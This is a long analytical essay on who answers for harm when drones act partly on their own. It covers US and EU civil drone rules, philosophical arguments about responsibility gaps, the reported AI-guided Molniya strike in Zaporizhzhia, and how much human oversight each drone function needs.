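People accept these decisions partly because they agree about the goal. The pilot, the drone's owner and the tree's owner all want the drone to miss the branch, and they seldom care which way it goes. Bad decisions are also easy to detect because the drone hits something, so developers can count the collisions and improve the software. If the software mistakes something else for a launcher, the error may never be discovered if nobody inspects the wreckage.

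Automating perception can do more harm than automating decisions. Software that labels vehicles for attack only automates perception, while software that steers a drone around a tree also decides where to go, but the vehicle labels need much closer checking. The boundary between perception and decisions still helps show where a person's judgement enters. However, it is a poor measure of risk unless that person can see the evidence, has independent reasons to question it, and would change the outcome by doing so.

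Even obstacle avoidance can involve a disputable decision. A drone over a street festival might avoid a lamp post by swerving above a crowd when stopping would have been safer for the people below. Its software may have detected both the post and the people correctly, but someone still had to decide in advance whether the drone should treat the space above a crowd as free.

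## Who answers for harm when software did part of the flying

Suppose the drone at the street festival swerves above the crowd, clips a string of lights and falls on someone. The pilot, the company that sent the drone or the firm that wrote its software might have to answer for the injury. The aviation authority may take away a licence, a civil court may order somebody to pay, and a prosecutor may bring charges. Each action can be against a different person or company.

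In the US, Part 107 governs most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds. It requires every flight to have a named remote pilot in command, a certified person who "is directly responsible for and is the final authority as to the operation". The pilot must make sure that the drone won't endanger anyone if it goes out of control "for any reason", including a software fault. The pilot must also be able to direct the drone in flight.

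The rule holding the pilot responsible is easy to justify when the pilot steers by hand. It is still reasonable when software flies a route over a single roof, because the pilot switched the software on and can take over. But the rule determines only who answers to the FAA. An injured resident could still sue the pilot's employer or the drone's maker under state law.

### From a pilot to a company

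The FAA's proposed Part 108 would cover routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight and would drop the role of remote pilot in command. *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, which the FAA published in August 2025, describes its aim as "a predictable and clear pathway for safe, routine, and scalable" drone operations. A delivery company can't easily scale up if the law requires a separate certified pilot for each drone.

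Two positions would replace the pilot, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. An operations supervisor would be responsible for "overall safety and security", including staff training. Flight coordinators would supervise the drones in the air and step in when safety required it. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need a pilot certificate. Companies with larger fleets or heavier aircraft would also need a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards.

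Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes the change as a move from "Individual Certification to Organizational Accountability". The law firm Perkins Coie emphasizes the operations supervisor, who is still an individual. The difference could matter after an accident. A supervisor who can ground the fleet is a sensible person to hold responsible, but a company could give the title to someone whose warnings its managers ignore.

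Many operators objected to the coordinator's role. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they warned that coordinators would send high-level commands through automated systems and could not fly the aircraft directly. They argued that this would remove human intervention as a backstop and stop existing businesses that rely on skilled pilots from operating. Those businesses have a commercial reason to object, but the concern is fair. A coordinator whose screen offers only "land", "hold" and "return" can't steer a falling drone away from a playground, and shouldn't be blamed for failing to.

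Part 108 could also shift responsibility to people outside the company. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, as Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. This would not apply near airports, in busy airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of an old crop-spraying aeroplane could be at fault for hitting a delivery drone that is very hard to see from a cockpit. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

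None of this is law yet, and the final rule may differ from the proposal. Ryan reported on 3 December 2026 that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. Congress set a deadline of 7 December for issuing it.

### European rules and the maker's liability

EU Regulation 2019/947 already gives duties to both the operator, which can be a company or a person, and the remote pilot. The operator must set procedures and choose a competent remote pilot for each flight. When the drone flies itself, the remote pilot is the person who monitors its course and can intervene at any time.

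Under the regulation, a flight is autonomous and has no remote pilot if nobody can intervene. For such flights in the "specific" category, which need authorisation because of their risk, the operator must still assign the pilot's safety tasks to somebody for every phase of the flight.

National law mostly determines who compensates the victim. In Germany, for example, the keeper of an aircraft must pay for injuries it causes to people on the ground, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A person hit by a parcel drone there doesn't have to work out whether the pilot or the software made the mistake.

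The EU's new Product Liability Directive also makes it easier to claim compensation from the maker. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that the maker was careless.

Suppose a maker sells a camera drone in January 2027 and sends out an update in June that makes it ignore thin branches. The drone hits a branch and falls on a walker. The maker can't defend itself by pointing out that the drone was safe when it left the factory, because the maker controlled the update. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the drone was defective. These rules matter a great deal when the software is a neural network, because the walker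 has no realistic way of finding the fault alone.

The directive doesn't compensate a roofing firm for damage to equipment that it uses only for work. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who improves ArduPilot is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that sells a drone with ArduPilot built in is liable for defects in the whole product.

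### The responsibility gap

Deciding who must pay compensation doesn't settle who deserves blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour because they know how it will behave and can control it. But if that behaviour comes from what the machine has learned, its makers and users may be unable to predict it. Matthias concluded that blaming them would be unfair, so society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

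Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and considered three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more it acts on its own, the less its actions reflect their instructions.
- The commander who sent it accepted a risk but did not choose that particular victim.
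- The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing.

Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death. He concluded that using a weapon is wrong if nobody can fairly be held answerable for the deaths it causes.

Critics reply that the people who design, approve and launch a machine remain answerable for those acts. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers, commanders and political leaders share responsibility according to their influence over what the weapon does. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a duty to regulate its design.

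The critics are right that people can be blamed for a failure even if they couldn't predict that particular one. Suppose tests show that a delivery drone lands dangerously once in 10,000 trips, and a company plans 50,000 trips a year. Nobody can predict which landings will go wrong, but the company should expect about five a year. If it starts the service anyway, it has chosen that risk and can be asked whether the risk was acceptable.

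The argument for a gap in responsibility is stronger when many people each contribute a little to the harm. One engineer picks training pictures that are slightly too sunny, another sets a threshold slightly too high, and a manager approves flights at dusk. Each choice might be reasonable alone, yet together they could injure someone. A court can make the company pay, but criminal law usually needs an individual who intended the harm or was seriously careless, and there may not be one. The same problem arises with bridges and medicines, so learning software mostly worsens an existing problem. Naming a person who must approve the whole system and has the power to refuse would close much of the gap in advance.

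### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, warned of the opposite mistake, in which the nearest person is blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame went to the operators, and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where much of it went to the pilots.

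A later case shows how hard the line is to draw. In 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona as she walked her bicycle across a road. US investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety practices. The driver had a real chance to prevent the death, but Uber had chosen the software and assigned her to watch it alone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

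Drone supervisors can have much less chance to help. Suppose a child runs under a delivery drone just as it starts its final descent from 10 metres at 2 metres a second, and the drone's software immediately raises an alarm. The supervisor takes three seconds to find the drone on the screen, two to understand the picture and half a second to send a stop command. The drone lands after five seconds, half a second before the command arrives.

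Even this assumes that the supervisor is free. In the earlier example of one pilot with ten drones, the queueing calculation gives about a 22% chance that the pilot is free when a drone needs help. The pilot would usually be unable to follow a rule to step in whenever safety requires it. Whoever assigned ten drones to one pilot is more responsible for the resulting harm than the pilot who was helping another drone.

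It is fair to blame a supervisor only if they had a usable warning, enough time to act on it and a command that would have worked. If any of these was missing, investigators should look instead at whoever designed the job.

### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that the public won't reliably make these distinctions. In three surveys, Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz (2019) described a military dilemma in which a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. The strike risked killing a child, but cancelling it risked a terrorist attack.

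About 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51% were comfortable making them about the drone. Among those who were comfortable, more than 80% thought the decision-maker should launch, whether human or artificial. They blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but did not show the same pattern when blaming the artificial agents. Malle and colleagues suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that justified the launch, and were less ready to see a machine that way.

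An armed drone is at least as much a part of a chain of command as its pilot, since somebody bought it, armed it and sent it. If people forget this when they hear the word "autonomous", the commanders who gave the orders may escape blame. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds (2006), when a delivery robot had more autonomy, participants blamed the robot more and themselves and the other people involved less.

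Shared control seems to have a different effect. In a study by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), participants judged crashes in which a human driver and an automated car had both made mistakes. They blamed the human more, as one would expect from Elish's warning. Juries hear evidence and argument that survey respondents don't, so these results are a poor forecast of verdicts. But they suggest that a drone's maker could gain from calling it "supervised" and a commander from calling it "autonomous".

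### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia's self-targeting drones have made these arguments a practical problem. On 3 July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun mass use of an autonomous version of the Molniya, a small fixed-wing attack drone, in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) quotes his warning that drone detectors no longer kept people safe. Many detectors pick up radio signals, which a drone with no radio link does not send.

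Three days later, a Molniya flew towards a petrol station in the city, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* gave the regional governor's first count of two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), in The New York Times, is the fullest account. It draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

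Part of their evidence is that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and are powerful enough to run recognition software. The officials said the computer's contents weren't encrypted, so they could see stored terrain images, which would let the drone follow landmarks, and code showing which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

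No single part would be enough to show that the drone was operating autonomously. Ordinary terminal guidance also needs a computer, and a drone flown through a fibre-optic cable needs no control antenna and sends out no radio signals, so investigators have to rule out a cable. The drone might also have used its camera only to navigate to fixed coordinates. The recognition code is the best evidence against that, if it was running on the fatal flight. Together, the findings make a strong case that nobody was steering and a good case that the software was looking for its own target.

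There are still reasons for caution. The evidence came from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. They showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its products, but that doesn't show what software they ran. Russia had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo published *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

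Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She had reason to specify Russian drones and civilian deaths. CSIS had already reported civilian casualties from the V2U, though "casualties" can mean injuries. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that ten autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers after being sent towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier to attack whatever they met. Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, with no reported deaths.

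### What people chose and what software chose

People picked the city and the petrol station. They also decided what the software should learn to attack, how much explosive the drone should carry, and that nobody could call it back. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Meduza reports that Ukraine says the tests in Zaporizhzhia had been going on since May, so people also chose to keep testing over an inhabited city.

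If the investigators are right, the software kept the drone on course and picked the object to hit once it was close. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone then could not get around a building near the station, a much more basic task.

The three people therefore died because the drone flew badly, and no report suggests that it mistook them for propane tanks. Better flying might not have saved them, since a drone that reached the tanks could have caused a larger explosion with people nearby. People made the most harmful choice, to attack the petrol station, before the launch.

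The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilian objects. A petrol station can become a lawful target if, for example, it fuels an army's vehicles and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the attackers must take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians. Nobody has published a reason for choosing this station. The people who chose it would have to supply one, and their guilt wouldn't depend on whether a pilot or a program picked the fuel tank.

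Sparrow's gap would be wider in a different case. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search open country for artillery, and the software attacks a combine harvester because its unloading pipe looks like a gun barrel. The commander didn't choose the farmer as a target, and the developers may have tested the software honestly. Their responsibility would depend on how often the software made such mistakes in tests, whether the commander knew that error rate and whether anyone had checked the area for farms.

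### "Making decisions" or a "preprogrammed tool"

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

Minaiev and Kushnikov may agree about how the drone worked. If it had been trained to recognise propane tanks and several stood at the station, people had chosen the type of object and software chose which one to hit. Minaiev emphasises the software's choice, which no person could stop, while Kushnikov emphasises the choices people made earlier. Kushnikov's description is the better guide to blame in this case, though "preprogrammed" may suggest too much predictability, because nobody can list in advance every object that a trained network will identify as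 a tank.

Rights groups told The New York Times that such weapons leave robots to interpret international law. In this strike, people seem to have settled the legal question, rightly or wrongly, when they put a petrol station into the drone's instructions. Some experts argue instead that AI can make weapons safer because, unlike an artillery shell, it can check what is there before striking. That could be true of a drone that calls off its attack when it recognises people. The officials described code for finding objects to attack, and if its makers left out any code for sparing bystanders, they should answer for that.

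Each meaning of "autonomous" directs attention to different people:

| Meaning | Did the drone fit it? | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot can intervene | Yes, if it had no link | Whoever approved flying it without one |
| Does its task from its own sensing | It appears to have tried, but hit a building | Developers, testers and whoever judged it ready |
| Copes with unforeseen events | No, and a city is full of foreseeable buildings | Whoever sent it into a city |
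| Chooses how to reach a goal | Yes, for the final approach | Whoever set the goal |
| Selects and engages targets | Probably | Whoever chose the target type and authorised the launch |

The last row is less certain than it looks. By the Pentagon's test, which doesn't bind Russia, the drone was semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if people had selected a specific group of targets for it. "The propane tanks at this station" might count as such a group, while "any propane tank near here" would not. Which description fits depends on whether the drone would have attacked tanks across the road if it had found none at the station.

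Nvidia has less to answer for than anyone else in the table. It told Kramer that it doesn't sell the computer in Russia and that resellers offer it widely. Student projects and warehouse robots use the same computer. A company that knowingly supplied the recognition software for the tests would have much more to answer for.

### The records an investigator would need

To work out who was responsible, an investigator needs a record of what people decided before the flight. For the Zaporizhzhia strike, that means the order naming the station, the name of the officer who approved it, the list of target types and the results of earlier tests. If earlier drones had flown into buildings, the person who approved the next launch had been warned.

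The investigator also needs a record of the flight. A useful log would include the drone's position estimates, each object the software detected, the confidence score for each detection, and the steering commands that followed, all with times and pictures. It could show whether the drone had selected a tank as its target before it hit the wall or was still trying to find the station. The accounts in Meduza and The Insider describe stored terrain images and target types, which show what the drone could do, but they don't describe such a log.

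Record-keeping for civil drones could become much better. The FAA says its proposed Part 108 would require a company operating drones to record each flight's path, purpose and assigned staff, along with maintenance and training. The company would also have to report any loss of control or communication, and any operation that caused more than $500 of property damage. Manufacturers would have to keep testing data and track changes to the aircraft's configuration.

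Those records would identify the coordinator on duty but might not show whether the coordinator could have prevented the accident. To establish that, the company would also have to save what the coordinator's screen displayed, when each alarm sounded, how many other drones needed attention at the time and how long the drone took to respond to a command. In the case of the child under the delivery drone, the times alone would show that the coordinator's command came half a second too late.

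The people who hold such logs may have reasons to hide or destroy them. European courts will be able to presume that a drone was defective if its maker withholds evidence. Nobody has comparable power over a Russian drone unit, and the Ukrainian investigators could read the Molniya's code only because its makers had left it unencrypted.

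## How much human oversight each function needs

Oversight has to work while a person can still change what the drone does, so a flight log that helps an investigator after somebody has been hurt is not enough. Nearly every government and campaign group in the debate wants people to keep some control over armed drones, but they disagree about what the person must do and when.

### The standards in their own words

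The Department of Defense directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". The US government told UN talks in Geneva in 2018 that the right level could differ between weapons, situations and "even across different functions in a weapon system".

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a person to approve every attack, though many people, including officers, think the directive does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who believed this in 2021 and calls him "simply wrong" about the 2012 version. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon itself maintained that under the directive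 a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The directive lets three senior officials approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. They review it before formal development and again before fielding. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". All human judgment can therefore happen before launch.

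Semi-autonomous weapons, including drones with ordinary terminal guidance, are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for other weapons when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

The wording may soon change. The June 2026 memorandum ordered an update, which Just Security described in July as still pending. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary that a rushed revision could weaken safeguards, which he said include geographic limits and the ability to end an attack. The phrase about judgment may survive even so, because a Senate committee's draft defence bill would put it into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

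Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" since 2013, when the British group Article 36 proposed the phrase. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it.

Under the first condition, which they called tracking, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck because it carries ammunition, but would call off the attack if the truck had a red cross on its side. A drone that would attack either way fails the condition on its own. But the "system" includes people, so the condition may still be met if an operator notices the red cross and can stop the drone.

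The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do. That person must also accept that others can fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each act, so a well-tested weapon used against warships in an empty stretch of sea might meet both with nobody watching. Having an operator approve each flag may satisfy neither condition if the operator has no means of judging the flags. It is hard to decide how many reasons a system must respond to. Software might learn to recognise a red cross, but weighing a truck's military value against the risk to a family walking past it is much harder. The conditions are therefore more useful for investigating what went wrong with a drone than for certifying one.

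Some official standards combine the two approaches. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes British doctrine as seeking "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Either wording is broad enough that two armies could accept it and still field quite different drones.

The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for limits that are easier to check. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand and predict, and on those that target people. For all others it wanted four kinds of restriction:

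- targets must be military by nature, as a tank is;
- the weapon's area, duration and scale of use must be limited;
- civilians must not be present where it operates;
- a person must supervise it and be able to switch it off in time.

The first restriction would have barred a self-targeting drone from attacking the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even if an army bought its fuel there.

### No treaty yet

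The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

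Løvold clearly wanted a treaty and blames the United States as well as Russia for the weak result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes it to opposition from big arms producers, including both countries. The agreement doesn't settle whether any future instrument will be binding, and it sets no standard of human control. For now, the limits on an armed drone come from the existing laws of war and any policy its government adopts.

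Civil rules are more specific about human intervention. In the EU's "open" category, the remote pilot must be able to keep control of the drone, except when the link is lost, and must end a flight that endangers people or other aircraft. The EU's standard scenario for flights beyond the pilot's sight also requires a drone that can keep itself inside a programmed boundary and a way for the pilot to end the flight that doesn't depend on the autopilot. US rules also require that the pilot be able to direct the drone in flight.

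### Steering, approving and setting limits

A person can oversee a drone by steering it, by approving each important act, or by setting limits before it leaves.

A pilot who steers the drone remotely has the most control when something unexpected happens, because they watch the whole approach and can turn away for a reason no checklist mentioned. But this requires one pilot per drone and a link that lasts until the approach ends.

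Approval takes much less of a person's time. The drone flies itself and prompts the operator for a decision when it has found something. The operator needs a working link at that moment, a picture good enough to decide from, and time to look at it.

Limits set before launch work without a communications link. A person decides what the drone may do, where, for how long and how many times. Unlike a pilot on a final approach, that person has time to think and consult a lawyer. The drawback is that the limits reflect only what people knew at launch.

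A veto is easy to confuse with approval because the operator may see the same picture and the same two buttons in both cases. But if the operator is too busy to answer or the link drops, a drone that needs approval holds off, whereas a drone that allows a veto goes ahead. For an armed drone, the first design risks missing a real target, and the second risks attacking something the operator would have rejected.

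### Twenty seconds

The time available for live approval is often shorter than it looks. A drone 500 metres from its target and flying at 25 metres a second will arrive in 20 seconds. For much of that time, the operator may be unable to approve the target because they can't yet see what it is.

Suppose the camera's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees horizontally. At 500 metres, the view is about 577 metres across, so each pixel covers about 45 centimetres and a five-metre vehicle is about 11 pixels long. If the operator needs about 22 pixels to tell an ambulance from an armoured carrier, they have to wait until the drone is within about 250 metres of the vehicle.

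The drone also needs room to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, moving 20 metres off its path takes √(2 × 20 / 10), or two seconds. For the operator, we use the same 5.5 seconds below as in the earlier example of the child under a delivery drone.

| What happens | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is 500 metres from the target | – | 20 seconds |
| It flies on until the vehicle is recognisable | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
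| Video and command delays | 0.2 seconds | 9.8 seconds |
| The operator finds the vehicle on the screen, judges it and presses a button | 5.5 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| The drone turns far enough to miss | 2 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

One operator with one drone can only just manage this. If a second drone needs a decision at the same moment, the operator reaches it 5.5 seconds late, with only 2.3 seconds to spare. Slowing the drone to 12.5 metres a second would help, because the last 250 metres would take 20 seconds instead of ten, but the drone would also be easier to shoot down. A zoom lens would help too, since it makes the vehicle recognisable from further away.

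Once the link is lost, the operator can no longer give live approval, and any earlier approval starts to go out of date. Suppose the operator approves an attack and the link fails 300 metres from the target, so the drone flies unsupervised for 12 seconds. If its explosive is dangerous within 20 metres and the nearest civilians are 100 metres from the target, they would have to move 80 metres towards it to be in danger. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second would take 53 seconds, so the approval is still fairly safe if the civilians are on foot. It isn't safe near a road, because a car at 50 km/h would cover the 80 metres in less than six seconds.

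Approval to strike could expire after a set time, based on how quickly a bystander could reach the target. The drone would break off if it couldn't strike before then. This would make terminal guidance less useful near busy roads, but it would reflect human judgment more faithfully than treating a mark on a screen as valid until impact.

### The Swedish test

Without a link, people can constrain a drone only through limits set beforehand. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports a test in which a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, relying on an area a person had drawn on a map. The drone would probably be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because drawing an area doesn't select a target.

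A boundary can keep a drone away from a nearby town if the drone's position estimate is accurate enough. Suppose the estimate can be wrong by up to 50 metres, as may happen when the drone navigates by landmarks under jamming. To stay inside a square 500 metres on each side, it has to keep an estimated 50 metres from every edge, which leaves a square 400 metres on each side, or 64% of the area. If the designers don't allow for the error, the drone can strike outside the boundary while its log records the strike as inside.

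A boundary does nothing to make the software better at recognising targets. Suppose the area covers one square kilometre and contains 20 civilian vehicles, and the software has a 5% chance of mistaking any one of them for a target. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the area is a quarter of the size and contains five vehicles, the chance falls to 23%. But if the drone searches for half an hour and another vehicle drives in every two minutes, it encounters 15 more and the chance rises back to 64%. The Red Cross is right to ask for limits on both area and duration, since a small area doesn't stay safe for long if people can enter it. Its demand that civilians be absent would reduce the risk more than either limit, but somebody has to check that no civilians are there and keep them out.

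A limit on the number of attacks is the easiest limit to guarantee. A drone with one bomb can attack only once, however often its software fails. But if a commander sends a hundred such drones into the same area, they can still make up to a hundred attacks.

Limits also depend on the judgment of the person who sets them. Someone could draw a precise target area around a hospital, and a drone attack that stayed within it would still be a crime.

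A single successful strike is evidence that a drone can find and hit a target inside the permitted area, but it is hardly any evidence that the drone would avoid hitting anything else. To test that, testers would need to put likely targets just outside the boundary, park a bus inside it and move a dummy pedestrian into the area after launch. They would then need about 300 consecutive flights without a violation to be 95% confident that the drone breaks its limits on fewer than one flight in a hundred.

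### From stabilising to aborting

The standards require little live oversight of most flying and much more of an attack. Applied to each function of a small drone, they would require roughly the following:

| Function | "Appropriate judgment" | "Meaningful human control" | Red Cross limits | Civil rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise | Tests before use | Somebody who understands when it fails | None specific | A way to end the flight |
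| Avoid obstacles | Tests before use | Software that takes account of people as well as walls | None specific | A pilot who can intervene |
| Navigate | Area and time that fit the commander's intentions | A route that changes if there is good reason to stay away | Limits on area and duration | A pilot who can intervene, and a boundary for some flights |
| Recognise objects | Realistic tests | Categories that cover whatever would change the decision | Only objects that are military by nature | Depends on the task |
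| Choose a target | A person selects it, or senior officials approve the weapon | A system that responds to reasons against attacking, and a person who understands it | No human targets, no civilians present, supervision | Not applicable |
| Abort | The weapon stops or asks if it can't keep within its limits | Any good reason to stop has an effect | A person who can switch it off in time | The pilot must end a dangerous flight |

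How much human oversight a function needs depends mostly on how much harm a mistake can do, whether anyone can undo it, and how long a person has to step in.

Stabilising corrections happen too quickly for a person to approve each one. A failure can drop a drone on somebody, so people have to test the controller in strong wind beforehand and fit a parachute where a fall would be dangerous.

Obstacle avoidance is nearly as fast, so the pilot has to slow the drone down or take over before it enters a difficult spot. Before the flight, somebody should also set the places it must not swerve into.

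A supervisor usually has minutes to correct a navigation error. If a mapping drone takes a poor route, its supervisor can call it back and lose only some battery charge. For most civil flights, it is enough oversight to set a destination and a boundary and have an alarm sound if the drone leaves its route. An armed drone needs stricter checks on its position, because a navigation error can take it to the wrong village.

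A recognition result can be corrected until somebody acts on it. Nobody can check every picture, but a search team can check a random sample of those in which the software found nothing. People should also approve the categories, the alarm threshold and the conditions in which the software may run. For example, a team shouldn't rely at dusk on a detector that has passed tests only in daylight.

The Department of Defense directive applies this idea to weapons. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its targets or surroundings become substantially different. A semi-autonomous drone doesn't need that review when a brigade takes it from open fields into a town, although the directive requires monitoring for changes that call for more tests. If recognition largely determines which target is chosen, the move into the town deserves the same attention for both kinds of weapon.

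Choosing a target needs the strictest oversight, because nobody can reverse a death and the facts may change within seconds. Where the link is good, a person should approve each attack, with enough time and detail to reject it. People tend to follow a wrong label when rushed, so pressing an approval button with only two seconds to decide shouldn't count. Where the link is likely to fail, the options are an approval that expires, tight limits in a place without civilians, or not sending the drone.

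Supporters of autonomous weapons object that waiting for human approval gives the enemy time to act. This is a good argument when defending a base against a volley of incoming drones, because the targets are machines and a delay could kill the people inside. The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review for this reason. The argument is weaker for a drone looking for trucks to attack behind the front, since the attacker chose when to launch and can usually try again.

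### Stopping is different from starting

Attacking and aborting can have different rules, though designers often treat them as one decision with two outcomes. An attack should require a person's decision, but either that person or the software should be able to stop it.

A needless abort usually does much less harm than a wrongful attack. Suppose software wrongly detects a bystander and aborts one valid attack in ten, and every abort loses the drone. The army then has to launch 11% more drones to carry out the same number of attacks (1 / 0.9). At $550 a drone, that adds about $61 to each completed attack. If an army won't pay that to spare some of the people its drones would otherwise kill, the technology isn't to blame.

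Aborting a strike can also do harm. Soldiers under fire may be depending on it, and an enemy who learns which markings make the drone abort can paint them on a tank. The drone is also still armed after an abort. If it can't fly home, it has to crash somewhere its explosive won't hurt anyone, and a person should choose that place before launch.

Civil drones have a milder form of the same problem, since landing immediately is safe only in some places. "Abort" should therefore mean a specific action, such as "climb and return" or "land in the nearest clear area", that somebody has checked for each part of the route.

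### Control over the parts and over the whole

Critics can object that dividing oversight by function hides a loss of control over the whole drone. Each function may have a sensible safeguard while nobody controls the combined result. Five teams could each be satisfied with a 2% failure rate for their own function, but if the failures are independent, at least one function will fail on about one flight in ten (1 − 0.98⁵).

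The functions can also cause a mistake together even when none of them breaks down, because the people responsible for each may rely on someone else to catch errors. Suppose the navigation team accepts an error of 150 metres because it expects the operator to check the picture. The recognition team trains its software to find trucks and assumes the drone will be in the right place. The operator sees a truck, as expected, and assumes the software wouldn't have marked one outside the target area. The drone then destroys a farmer's truck in the next field.

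The best reply is that a list of functions makes those assumptions visible. An investigator could find the 150-metre error and ask who was supposed to notice it. With only a general promise of human control, such as the Pentagon's "in the loop" statement, the investigator would have nowhere to start. But dividing up the functions helps only if someone then tests them together, which is another reason to name a person who can reject the whole drone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition also supports naming such a person, because it requires someone who understands what the whole system can do.

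The directive does require realistic tests of the complete weapon, including a search for unexpected behaviour. These tests need staff, and the Pentagon has few people doing related work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings from the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies. By February 2026, the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts for that work. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished. Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

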